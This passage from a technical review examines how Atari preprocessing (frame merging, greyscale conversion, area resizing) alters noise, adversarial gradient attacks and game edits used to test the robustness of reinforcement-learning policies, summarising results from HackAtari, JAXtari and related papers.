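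Stacking then prolongs the effect of any detail that survives the earlier preprocessing. A bright flash that lasts a sixtieth of a second stays in the four-image stack for four decisions, moving back one place each time, so it can influence the policy's actions for more than a quarter of a second.

Some inputs keep an image for longer. For part of its training on Montezuma's Revenge, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* adds a fifth image to the input, taken at the last reward. A flash at that moment could stay in the input until the next reward, which may take a long time to come in this game.

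### What current Atari libraries do

The libraries agree more on the 84 × 84 size than on the resizing method. Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 use OpenCV's area method, as does Google's research library Dopamine, according to theovincent's *Atari of Dopamine*. The *Atari* documentation for EnvPool, a library that runs many games in parallel, lists area resizing as the default, with an option to turn it off. Some research code instead uses OpenCV's plain bilinear method, which skips every fifth row.

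JAXAtari, the library behind Delfosse and colleagues' rewritten games, differs most. Its pixel wrapper resizes images only on request, using JAX's bilinear method with smoothing left on. It draws only the last frame of each group of four and doesn't merge frames. The library's merging option applies only to the list of object positions that some policies receive instead of images. A one-frame flash, bright or dark, therefore reaches the network only if it falls on the last frame of a group, which happens for one in four starting frames. If a game draws an object on alternate frames, the object appears in either every processed image or none, because four is even.

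| Pipeline | Frames used from each four | Order of steps | Resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farama Foundation | last two, merged | grey, merge, resize | area |
| Stable-Baselines3 | last two, merged | merge, grey, resize | area |
| Dopamine, according to theovincent | last two, merged | grey, merge, resize | area |
| *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* | last two, merged | merge, grey, resize | bilinear, after max-pooling in Venture |
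| JAXAtari | last one | resize, grey | optional, bilinear with smoothing |

Dopamine and JAXAtari also fill the first stack differently. Dopamine fills the three empty places with zeros (black images), whereas JAXAtari uses four copies of the first image. But when an episode ends during a run, JAXAtari's pixel wrapper adds the new episode's first image to the existing stack without clearing it, so a visual change in the last images of one episode can influence the first three decisions of the next.

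Gymnasium's standard preprocessing wrapper ignores the image returned by the wrapper inside it and takes a new one directly from the emulator. If a tester adds noise to the raw frame in the natural way, by putting a noise wrapper around the game and the preprocessing wrapper around that, the noise never reaches the network and the policy keeps its score at every noise level. The same arrangement works in Stable-Baselines3, where the preprocessing uses the returned image. A tester can detect the problem by saving one network input with the noise and one without it, then subtracting them.

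The position of the noise wrapper also matters in Stable-Baselines3. The library merges frames in one wrapper, then converts and resizes them in another. A noise wrapper placed between them edits the merged frame, so every edit, including one that darkens pixels, lasts for a whole decision. The flash table applies only to edits made before the merge.

### When training and testing use different software

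A tester who rebuilds a pipeline from a paper's description may pick a different resizing method from the one used in training. The clean score then already reflects an unintended visual change. The best measurements of such mismatches come from image recognition studies from 2021 and 2023.

*SysNoise* (2023) measured them on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network assigns photographs to one of 1,000 categories. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard recognition network, with one resizing method and tested it with others. These are the percentages of photographs it classified correctly:

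| Resizing in training | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with OpenCV bilinear | Tested with Pillow nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 75.3 | 72.2 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.7 | 75.3 |
| Random mixture of methods | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 |

Switching between Pillow's and OpenCV's bilinear resizing after training lowered performance by about one percentage point in either direction. Switching to nearest-neighbour resizing lowered it by 4.4 points after training on Pillow's smoothed images, but by only 1.4 after training on OpenCV's, probably because OpenCV's images already contained some aliasing that the network had learned to handle. Training on a random mixture nearly removed these differences, and performance was less than half a point lower than when training and testing used the same software.

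Most of the other mismatches had smaller effects. Switching the program that decodes JPEG files from Pillow to FFmpeg lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.4% to 75.3%. Converting colours to a video format and back lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points, though Swin-Tiny, a network of a different design, lost 1.2 points. A very small network made for microcontrollers lost 9.3 points with the worst resizing method. With all the mismatches combined, including some inside the network's own calculations, ResNet-50 lost 3.95 points.

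Adversarial training prepares a model for computed worst-case changes to its input, but it gave mixed results against changes of software. Wang, who also worked on *SysNoise*, and colleagues released ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet versions prepared with different software. In their tests, nearest-neighbour resizing lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 5.0 points and that of a moderately adversarially trained one by 2.3, though the second had started 1.9 points lower. *SysNoise* found that adversarial training increased the losses from resizing and decoding in some cases.

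Neither paper tested a policy, and their numbers do not apply directly to games. Atari frames come from an emulator and involve no JPEG decoding. Every resizing method leaves their large flat areas unchanged, but the methods differ far more on objects only a few pixels wide than on most of a photograph. A wrong move also changes every later frame and may lose a life or do no harm, whereas a misclassified photograph has no effect on the next one. The effect of different preprocessing software on a given policy is easy to measure by running the unmodified game with the training software and then with the substitute, over enough episodes to average out chance.

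## Applying noise, adversarial changes and image transformations

A tester who knows what preprocessing removes still has to choose a visual change, its strength and the point at which to apply it. Noise, blur and rotation test different weaknesses, and preprocessing alters each differently.

### What each kind of change tests

Adding random noise tests how much a policy depends on exact pixel values, but preprocessing can weaken the noise and brighten the picture. Suppose independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels is added to every colour channel of every raw Atari frame, which is then converted to grey, merged and resized by area. On a flat mid-grey background, the conversion cuts the standard deviation to 6.7 levels because the noise in the three channels partly cancels. Merging cuts it to 5.5 but also brightens the background by 3.8 levels, because it keeps the larger of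 two noisy values, which tends to be above the true one. Resizing leaves about 2.2 levels of noise, so the policy mainly receives a slightly brighter picture. The same noise added directly to the network input would stay at 10 levels and cause no brightening.

Brightness and contrast changes replace each pixel value v with av + b. They test whether a policy relies on absolute light levels or on the differences between them. Greyscale conversion, merging and area resizing all preserve such a change if a is positive, so editing the raw frame has the same effect as editing the network input, apart from rounding and clipping at 0 and 255. Colour inversion is an exception because a is negative. Inverting the raw frames darkens a bright object that the game draws on alternate frames, and merging then erases it.

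Blurring the image tests whether a policy relies on sharp edges and fine detail. Area resizing already averages patches of 2.5 × 1.9 raw pixels, so a light blur of the raw Atari frame adds little. JPEG compression also removes detail, but it works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and can leave visible edges between them. These blocks shrink to about 3 × 4 pixels in the network input if the tester compresses the raw frame, but stay at 8 × 8, nearly a tenth of the picture's width, if the tester compresses the network input itself.

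Shifts and rotations test whether a policy depends on the absolute positions of objects on the screen. In Pong, a shift moves the ball and the paddle together, so a policy that compares their positions can still play. Rotating an 84 × 84 image by one degree moves its corners by about one pixel and leaves its centre in place. Shifts and rotations both leave gaps at the border that the tester has to fill, and both can push an object out of view. Rotating the raw Atari frame also skews the network input slightly, because the later resize shrinks height more than width.

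Unlike all of these changes, an adversarial change depends on the policy under test, and it tests the worst case within a given limit instead of a typical one.

### Gradient attacks and their budgets

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest way to compute an adversarial change. The attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which each input value affects a chosen quantity. Here that quantity is a loss L, which grows as the policy moves away from a*, the action it would have chosen on the clean image. Every input value then moves by the same amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss:

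$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, a^*)\right)$$

The budget ε is the most that any pixel may change. On the 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels, and 0.05 is 12.75.

FGSM can do far more damage than random noise of the same size because its small effects add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a simplified policy's preference for one action over another is a weighted sum of its 28,224 inputs, with weights of equal size. FGSM moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, so its total effect is 28,224 times that of changing one input. If each input instead moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is only √28,224 = 168 times that of changing one input. FGSM therefore shifts the preference 168 times as far as the noise does. Real networks are not linear and their weights differ, so this figure only illustrates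 why the gap can be so large.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack in the quantisation experiments, is the iterated form of FGSM. It takes several smaller steps of size η and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, a^*)\right)\right)$$

The operation Π limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most ε and keeps all values between 0 and 1. PGD usually finds more harmful changes than FGSM because the most harmful direction shifts as the image changes.

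### Attacks on the network input, from 2017 to 2026

Two groups independently began this line of work in 2017: Huang and colleagues, and Kos and Song. According to Kos and Song's *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (2017), Huang and colleagues found that trained policies fail when an attacker makes small adversarial changes to every frame. Kos and Song attacked a Pong policy whose input images they had cropped, scaled to 42 × 42 pixels and converted to grayscale. FGSM succeeded with a budget of 0.001, while random noise of up to 0.02 did little harm and noise of up to 0.05 severely lowered the score.

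A change of 0.001 on a 0 to 1 scale is about a quarter of a grey level, which an 8-bit image cannot store. The comparison with noise is also imperfect because Kos and Song drew their noise from the range between 0 and the limit. It therefore never darkened a pixel, and noise of up to 0.05 brightened the picture by 0.025 on average. A cleaner control would randomly brighten or darken each pixel by exactly ε.

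They also varied when frames were altered. Altering only every tenth frame had little effect, but computing a new change every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as the full attack. They then attacked only when the policy's estimate of future reward was high, typically when the policy was about to score. This altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than altering 125 evenly spaced ones. The share of frames altered is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

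Training against such changes came to the fore with Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their setting, the attacker changes what the policy observes but leaves the game itself alone. They proved that the resulting loss of expected reward is at most a constant times the largest change the attacker can cause in the policy's action probabilities. Their method, state-adversarial training, therefore penalises a policy when its behaviour changes under small input changes. For DQN, the penalty for one image s is

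$$\max\left\{\max_{\hat{s}}\ \max_{a \neq a^*}\left[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)\right],\ -c\right\}$$

Q is the network's estimate of future reward, ŝ ranges over all images within the budget, and c is a small positive constant. The penalty stops falling once the Q-value of a* exceeds that of every other action by at least c, even on the worst image. The researchers either searched for the worst image with PGD or computed an upper bound on the penalty. The upper-bound method can also guarantee that no attack within the budget changes a given action.

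They used a budget of 1/255, exactly one grey level. The table gives average scores without an attack and under ten steps of PGD:

| Policy | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 34.0 → 0.0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| DQN trained with attacks on half the frames | 10.1 → −21.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| State-adversarial DQN, PGD version | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 |

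Simply showing the policy attacked frames during training lowered its normal scores and gave no protection. State-adversarial training worked much better, though the version in the table doesn't guarantee that any of the policy's actions will stay the same under attack.

Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) state in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that they changed frames already converted to grey and resized to 84 × 84. They attacked three kinds of policy in Pong, Breakout and Freeway with budgets of up to 0.01, or 2.55 grey levels. Random noise had no significant effect. At the full budget, every attack reduced the policies to the lowest possible score or close to it, except for a Freeway policy trained with PPO.

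FGSM computes a new change for each stack, so the attacker has to rewrite images that the policy has already stored. To avoid this, Tekgul and colleagues computed fixed patterns in advance. One of their attacks, UAP-O, adds the same pattern to every image throughout the game. With a budget of 0.01, it cut a DQN policy's score from 34 to 4 in Freeway and from 21 to −19.8 in Pong. Adding the pattern took 0.027 milliseconds, well within the roughly 17 milliseconds between frames.

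They also tested policies from Zhang and colleagues at larger budgets than the 1/255 used in training. In Pong, the policy kept its perfect score at 0.01 but scored between −14.6 and −21 at 0.02, depending on the attack. In Freeway, the policy scored 30 without an attack, at least 29.4 at 0.02 and about 21 at 0.05. All five attacks gave almost the same score at 0.05, which may mean that the policy kept walking forward whatever it observed, since that alone earns points.

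A result at one perturbation budget gives little idea of what happens at twice that budget. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a simulated running task whose inputs are measurements instead of images. Policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength did well at that strength, but the benefit carried over poorly to much weaker or stronger attacks. They also point out that a strong enough attack can make a task impossible even for a policy that has adapted to it. A useful test therefore covers budgets ranging from one that has no effect to one that no policy could withstand.

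A recent attack still alters the network input. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 40,000 recorded episodes of other attacks to train a network to produce changes that build on one another over time. The policies received a stack of four 84 × 84 greyscale images. The changes had an L2 limit of 1.5, meaning that the squared changes to all the pixels could add up to at most 1.5². An L2 limit is hard to compare with a limit on each pixel because, on a 0 to 1 scale, this one allows either a change of 2.3 grey levels to every value in the stack or a change from black to white in two pixels.

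A DQN policy that normally scored 356 in Breakout fell to 34 under FGSM and to 7 under the new attack. When the attackers had to compute their changes on substitute policies, the scores were 118 and 28. In Pong, where the normal score was 19.8, FGSM changes computed on a substitute lowered the score only to 18.4, while the new attack lowered it to −18.3. The Qbert results are less reliable because the averages for direct and substitute attacks are identical to two decimal places for every method, which looks like a copying error.

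He and colleagues also tried a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. With the filter, the Pong policy scored 17.7 under FGSM instead of −20.3, but only 3.0 under the new attack. Simple smoothing can remove most of the harm from FGSM, at least when the attack was not designed to counter it. Resizing also smooths images, so an attack that works on the network input may fail when applied to the screen image before resizing.

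### Why some input changes have no matching raw frame

Area resizing shows how this can happen. Suppose each raw row i of an Atari frame changes evenly by δᵢ grey levels, and no row may change by more than one level. The first two output rows then change by

$$\Delta_1 = 0.4\delta_0 + 0.4\delta_1 + 0.2\delta_2$$

$$\Delta_2 = 0.2\delta_2 + 0.4\delta_3 + 0.4\delta_4$$

FGSM may call for +1 in the first row and −1 in the second. The first requires δ₂ = +1 and the second requires δ₂ = −1, so no raw frame within the budget produces both. Subtracting the equations gives

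$$\Delta_1 - \Delta_2 = 0.4(\delta_0 + \delta_1 - \delta_3 - \delta_4) \leq 1.6$$

With a budget of 1 level, the nearest equal and opposite changes the raw frame can produce are +0.8 and −0.8. On a flat background these round to +1 and −1, so rounding can hide the shortfall. With a budget of 10 levels, the raw frame can produce only +8 and −8, and rounding does not make up the difference. Neighbouring output columns also share raw columns, so a full checkerboard of +10 and −10 would reach only about 59% of its intended strength on average.

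A tester could produce the +10 and −10 stripes by allowing raw changes of 12.5 levels, but should report this larger budget with the results. With plain bilinear resizing, the stripes fit within the original budget because neighbouring output rows use separate pairs of raw rows.

An attacker who can alter only the screen cannot make some changes to the network input, whatever the perturbation budget. These include values between grey levels, pixels darker than black, and edits to a frame already in the stack. Scores from attacks on the network input still measure how sensitive the network is, but they overstate what such an attacker could achieve.

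### Attacking through the whole pipeline

To measure what an attacker could do from the screen, the tester has to apply the budget to the raw frames and run the real preprocessing on them. The gradient then has to travel backwards from the network input to the raw pixels, through each step in turn:

- Rounding blocks the gradient just as quantisation does, and the same shortcut of skipping it in the gradient calculation gets around this.
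- In resizing, each raw pixel collects the gradients of the output pixels it contributes to, multiplied by its share in each.
- Merging passes the gradient to whichever frame supplied the larger value. In a still scene, the attacker therefore has to darken a pixel in both frames.
- Greyscale conversion multiplies the gradient by each channel's luminance weight. These weights are all positive, so FGSM moves red, green and blue in the same direction, and the pixel's grey level changes by the full budget unless a channel reaches 0 or 255.

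OpenCV's resizing functions do not provide gradients, so the tester can write the resize as a table of weights in software that computes gradients, then check its output against OpenCV's on a few frames.

The attack must also end with whole-number pixel values. With a budget of one level, each raw channel has at most three possible values: one lower, unchanged or one higher. Rounding after every PGD step would erase steps smaller than one level, so the attack needs to keep an unrounded copy until the end. The tester then runs the rounded frame through the original preprocessing software and judges the attack only by that frame's effect on the policy. As a check, the tester can run a second search that tries random changes and keeps the most harmful. If this search finds a more harmful change than the gradient attack does, the gradient calculation is probably failing somewhere.

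Timing also limits the attacker, who can alter only the newest frames because the three older images in the stack are already fixed when the policy chooses an action. An attacker at the screen must also change the first of the two merged frames before the second exists. A tester with access to the emulator could look ahead, but this would simulate a stronger attacker than any real one. A fixed pattern such as UAP-O avoids the problem because the same overlay goes on every raw frame, although the tester would have to recompute it through the pipeline.

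The random-noise control also has to start from the raw frame. Area resizing shrinks random pixel noise to about 40%, even before any effect of merging, but leaves broad patches of lighter or darker pixels almost unchanged. An attack can use such patches, so the gap between adversarial changes and random noise may be wider when both are applied to the raw frame than when both are applied to the network input.

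### Weather, blur and compression that change during an episode

Cameras more often face bad weather or poor light than an attacker, and these conditions can change while a policy is acting. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, built a benchmark for this from DeepMind Control tasks. At each step, it applies one of seven corruptions to the newly drawn colour image. The corruption has an 80% chance of continuing to the next step, so it lasts five steps on average, and its strength drifts slightly in the meantime. These are the typical strengths for a 64 × 64 image:

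| Corruption | What it does |
|---|---|
| Rain | adds 300 streaks, 3 to 9 pixels long, at 30% opacity |
| Snow | adds 600 flakes at 50% opacity |
| Haze | blends in light grey, from 0% at the top to 42% near the bottom |
| Motion blur | averages along a line of about 13 pixels in a random direction |
| Noise | adds noise with a standard deviation of 12.5 levels per channel |
| Low light | cuts brightness to 44% and adds noise of 10.5 levels |
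| JPEG | compresses at quality 34 |

The benchmark imitates motion blur and snow only coarsely. For every frame, it picks a new blur direction, regardless of how anything is moving, and new positions for the snowflakes. The simulator renders the image at about the size the network uses, so the corrupted image is not shrunk further.

Fang and colleagues tested DreamerV3, which learns to predict how its environment will respond and trains its policy on those predictions. Its average return over eight tasks fell from 769 to 562 when the visual corruption switched during an episode. The average was 594 when one corruption lasted the whole episode, so switching caused only a small part of the loss. The loss varied widely between tasks. Return fell from 749 to 13 in a running task with a simulated cheetah, but only from 974 to 915 in a walking task.

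A difference in preprocessing may explain part of the drop. Fang and colleagues trained these policies on images whose backgrounds another network had blanked out, but left the backgrounds in the corrupted images. The policies therefore faced unfamiliar backgrounds as well as the corruptions. Clean images with their backgrounds intact would have been a better baseline for measuring the effect of the corruptions alone. Their remedy, a network that repairs each image and blanks out the background, raised the average return to 730, but this figure also combines the effects of repairing the image and removing the background.

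Their robot experiments avoid this problem because the policy had trained on full scenes. The policy controlled an arm using images from two 640 × 480 cameras, which the software shrank to 224 × 168 before adding any artificial corruption. Area resizing would have reduced noise added to the original camera images to about a third of its amplitude, so adding the noise after resizing makes the test harsher at the same setting.

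On recorded images, corruptions of typical strength shifted the predicted joint positions by 0.63 degrees. The policy's randomness shifted them by 0.65 degrees between two runs on the same clean image, so these corruptions had little measurable effect. Even at full strength, rain, snow, haze, noise and JPEG compression changed the error in the predicted positions by at most 8%. Motion blur raised it by 134% and low light by 117%.

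With the arm in use, the policy completed all 40 trials on clean images, 20 placing a cube in a box and 20 placing a cup on a coaster. Motion blur at strength 0.6 reduced this to 3 of 40. At that strength, the blur spreads each point along a line of about 45 pixels, a fifth of the image's width.

The researchers also dimmed the room and added noise to the camera images, and the policy failed all 40 trials. When they instead darkened the images in software, at a strength of 0.9, it succeeded in at least 8 of 10 trials. The room may have been darker than the edited images, so the two tests are not exactly comparable. Even so, the results with darkened images were a poor guide to how the policy performed in a dim room.

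## Changing the colours and objects of the game itself

A tester can change an Atari game before the emulator draws the frame, just as dimming the room changed the scene before the camera recorded it. One way is to overwrite the console's memory while the original game runs. Another is to rewrite the game so that its colours, pictures and rules can be edited.

### Editing the console's memory

The source code of the Atari games is proprietary, but a running game keeps its state in the console's working memory, which the emulator can read and overwrite. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) released a library of such edits in *HackAtari*. They found that Freeway stores the colours of the cars in memory cells 77 to 86 and their speeds in cells 33 to 43. Writing 0 to all the colour cells turns every car black, and writing the same number to all the speed cells makes the cars drive in line.

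Some edits have no effect. Pong stores the vertical position of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but the game recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only edits to cell 21 move the paddle. A tester therefore has to look at the raw frames to confirm that an edit worked, because an edit that did nothing would make any policy look robust.

Memory editing also cannot change everything on the screen. For example, the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo are not in memory. HackAtari offers a second method that works in every game and replaces one pixel colour with another in the raw frame after the game has drawn it. This method is slower than memory editing, and it recolours everything that shares the chosen colour.

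### Black cars in Freeway

The 2024 experiments used PPO, a common training method that adjusts the probabilities of a policy's actions in small steps. The researchers trained policies on the original Freeway with three random seeds and tested them on a version where all the cars were black. They also trained policies on the black-car version and let a few people play both versions.

| Player | Original cars | Black cars |
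|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the original game | 31.4 | 24.6 |
| PPO, trained with black cars | not reported | 32.7 |
| People who had practised the original game | 21.7 | 29.3 |

As in DQN, the policies received four 84 × 84 greyscale images, so changing the cars from coloured to black could change only the brightness of their input. Retrained policies scored 32.7, which shows that the black cars were still visible in that input.

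In the original game, the cars have different colours, so their grey levels differ, some lighter than the road and some darker. Painting every car black sets them all to grey level 0, which reverses the contrast of the cars that were lighter than the road. It also removes a possible cue to speed, since each lane has its own car colour and speed.

If the software merged frames in the standard way, the recolouring also changed the apparent length of the cars. Merging keeps the brighter value of each pixel, so when a car moves one pixel between the two frames, a light car appears one pixel longer and a dark car one pixel shorter. Painting a light car black would therefore shorten it by two raw pixels, or about one pixel of the network input. The experiment does not separate the effect of colour from that of length, so "the policy is sensitive to car colour" describes the result imprecisely.

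The PPO policy lost 6.8 points when the cars turned black. That is 22% of its score, but the percentage probably understates the damage. Zhang and colleagues' Freeway policy still scored about 21 under the strongest attacks, when it may have been walking forward blindly. If a blind policy would score the same here, seeing the cars added only about 10 points to the PPO policy's score, and turning them black removed about two-thirds of that gain.

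The human scores are weaker evidence. At least three people played each game, and they always played the original for five minutes before switching to the variant, so their improvement may be due to practice. Still, the improvement suggests that black cars did not confuse them.

### The larger study of 2025

The library later grew to more than 200 variations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used it to test DQN, three later variants of DQN, PPO and Impala. All had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The researchers tested each policy for 30 episodes per variation, with sticky actions on.

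The paper gives the number of variations as both 30 and 32. Its full list contains 32, spread over 17 games. It also gives the number of human participants as both 134 and 128. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing, skipped a phase or had technical problems, so the human results are based on 128 people. The paper does not explain the figure of 134.

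Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played a single variation of it for 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games in this part of the study. They fell slightly in BankHeist and clearly in MsPacman, where the variation was a new maze. The comparison favours the humans because everyone played the variation last, as in 2024, and because people could keep learning while they played it, whereas the policies were frozen.

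The policies did much worse. Even Impala, which held up best among the policies that used ordinary images, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the same 15 variations. The measure, performance change, subtracts a random player's score. Bowling is therefore one of the ten even though Impala's score rose from 45 to 62, because the random player's score rose more, from 63 to 90. The random score of 63 for the original game is doubtful, since the same table lists 23 from earlier work.

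Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the choice of architecture affects robustness more than the choice of training algorithm. Their comparison of Impala and PPO cannot establish this, because PPO used the standard Atari network according to the main text but an Impala-style one according to the appendix. If the appendix is correct, the two had similar networks and something else explains the gap in robustness. Impala also ran on a separate machine with EnvPool, so its preprocessing may have differed.

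### Edits that change only the picture

Most of the 15 variations changed the game's rules, so a drop in score on those is hard to attribute to visual changes. The table shows edits from the full set that mainly change the picture. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

| Edit | DQN | PPO | Impala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
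| Breakout, ball and paddle red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| River Raid, new colour scheme | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |
| Star Gunner, mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

The PPO result in Freeway is almost the same as in 2024, despite the longer training. DQN fell to 10, well below what walking forward would probably earn, so it must have been reacting to the black cars in a way that lowered its score.

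The area of a visual change is a poor predictor of its effect on a policy's score. In Breakout, recolouring the bricks did little harm, although they cover far more of the screen than the ball and paddle. Recolouring the ball and paddle ruined every policy except Impala, which still lost three-quarters of its score. A policy has to track the ball closely to play well, and the colour of the bricks matters much less.

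In Boxing, the player's boxer is normally white and the opponent's is black. Pure red at full strength has a grey level of only 76 out of 255, so in greyscale a red boxer may look more like the opponent than like the original white one. The policies may therefore have failed to distinguish the boxer they controlled from the opponent. People did no worse with the red boxer, but they saw it in colour.

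Testing one recolouring is also not enough to judge how a policy handles recolouring in general. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested three alternative colour schemes in River Raid. A PPO policy that normally scored 7,849 fell to 393 and 453 with two of them, but scored 5,759 with the third. DQN showed the same pattern. The third scheme may be closer to the original in greyscale, which anyone with the frames could check before running the policy.

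### Edits that change the rules

In the Pong variation, the opponent's paddle stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the policy's side. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, even though every object looks as it did in training. The opponent normally follows the ball, so its paddle is a good clue to the ball's height, and Delfosse and colleagues argue that the policies had learned to rely on it. Impala's score fell only from 9 to 6. This is good evidence that the other policies learned a shortcut, but it concerns which objects a policy uses rather than how well it copes with unfamiliar images.

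Other variations remove the main source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found in 2024 that punching monkeys earned policies 4.5 times as much. In the 2025 study, removing the monkeys and falling coconuts cut PPO's score from 13,525 to 0 but raised people's from 460 to 2,431. The researchers call this variation a simplification, but it was not obviously simpler for PPO, because even policies trained on it from the start scored 0 in the 2024 experiments. Without monkeys to punch, an untrained policy making random moves never reaches a reward to learn from.

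Some edits that look purely visual also change the game's rules. One variation of Asterix replaces the hero with Obelix. A purely visual swap should not affect a random player's score, but it rose from 219 to 2,063, so the edit evidently changed how many points the objects were worth. Impala's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, but this performance change of about +7,000% does not reflect robustness. Comparing random scores is a quick first check, though it can miss rule changes that matter only to a skilled player.

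### Shields moved by one pixel

The smallest edit in the study moves the shields in Space Invaders one or three raw pixels to the right. Delfosse and colleagues say this change is often not even noticeable to people.

The shift remains after resizing. One raw pixel becomes about half an input pixel, and three become about 1.6. With area resizing, moving an edge with a contrast of 100 levels by one raw pixel changes the input pixels there by up to 52 levels. The exact pattern depends on where the edge falls on the input's pixel grid, so the three shields change in slightly different ways.

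| Policy | Original | Moved by 1 pixel | Moved by 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| Munchausen DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| Impala | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

The three-pixel shift clearly hurt all three DQN-type policies in the table: DQN and its variants Munchausen DQN and i-DQN. The effect of the one-pixel shift is less certain because scores in this game vary so much. DQN's 95% confidence interval was 2,305 to 7,020 before the shift and 949 to 2,302 after it, so the two intervals only just avoid overlapping. For Munchausen DQN, they overlap widely.

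The shields also block shots, so moving them changes the game slightly as well as the picture. A policy that had learned to fire from an exact spot beside a shield could now hit the shield. To separate the effects of these two changes, a tester could move the drawn shields without moving the places where shots collide with them. This is awkward in the original game but possible in a rewritten one.

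### Rewritten games

JAXtari, the 2026 library of rewritten Atari games by Delfosse and colleagues, lets testers make such edits in the game's code. An internal modification changes pictures, constants or rules before the program is compiled, and a post-step modification changes the game's state after each step. Testers can therefore move the ladders in Kangaroo, which is impossible by editing memory.

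The same freedom makes it easy to change two things at once. An example in the paper replaces the coconuts in Kangaroo with fireballs and also changes their width and height. If a policy then loses lives, the cause could be the unfamiliar picture or the larger obstacle. A ready-made Freeway modification replaces the chicken with a frog and the cars with bicycles, recolours the lanes and makes the score green. To find out which of these changes mattered, a tester has to apply them separately.

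Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 of the rewritten games and tested it on modified versions of them, running ten episodes for each of three seeds. Performance fell on most modifications, including some that made the game simpler. In several games, changing the sprites without changing the gameplay was enough to make the policies fail. These results agree with those from the original games and extend them to changes that can't be made by editing the game's memory.

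JAXtari drew its scenes directly at 84 × 84, so these policies received slightly different images from ordinary Atari policies. Shrinking a full frame by area averaging blends each object's edge with the background, so moving the object by one raw pixel changes the edge's brightness. If a renderer instead places small sprites at whole-pixel positions, nearly half of all one-pixel horizontal movements leave the image unchanged, and the rest move the object by a full input pixel. The one-pixel shield test would then produce either no change or almost twice the intended change.

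According to Delfosse and colleagues, policies do not transfer directly between independent simulators because small differences in implementation and random numbers can disrupt them. They give this as a reason for comparing learning curves instead of transferring trained policies, not as a measured result. In practice, a tester who wants to know how an existing Atari policy handles a recoloured car has to edit the original game, because JAXtari is only suitable for testing policies trained in it.

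### Replacing the picture with object masks

If policies fail because an object's appearance has changed, one remedy is to remove appearance from the input. Blüml and colleagues tried this with PPO on 12 Atari games. They took the position of each object from OCAtari, a library that reads objects from the emulator's memory, and prepared four alternatives to the usual grey image:

- Object masks keep the objects as they look and black out the background.
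- Binary masks replace each object with a white rectangle.
- Class masks give each type of object its own uniform shade.
- Planes, or object channels, put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.

All the policies trained on the original games. These are some of their scores before and after an edit:

| Edit | Grey image | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
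| Boxing, red and blue boxers | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| Breakout, ball and paddle red | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.8 → 23.1 | 33.1 → 22.4 | 33.0 → 33.4 | 33.2 → 33.3 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31.8 → 7.3 | 33.1 → 0 | 33.0 → 0 | 33.2 → 7.8 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 |

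Removing the background helped in Boxing and Breakout but not in Freeway, where performance fell as much with object masks as with the ordinary image. Those masks still showed the cars' appearance, which was what had changed. Policies using binary masks or planes were robust to all three recolourings.

That protection comes from the preprocessing. A black car and a yellow car produce the same white rectangle, so the processed images are nearly identical. This helps anyone who can obtain the rectangles, but it does not make the network itself more robust. It also depends on finding the objects. Here their positions were read from memory, which a change of colour does not affect, but a detector working from the image could fail on the recoloured game before the policy received any input.

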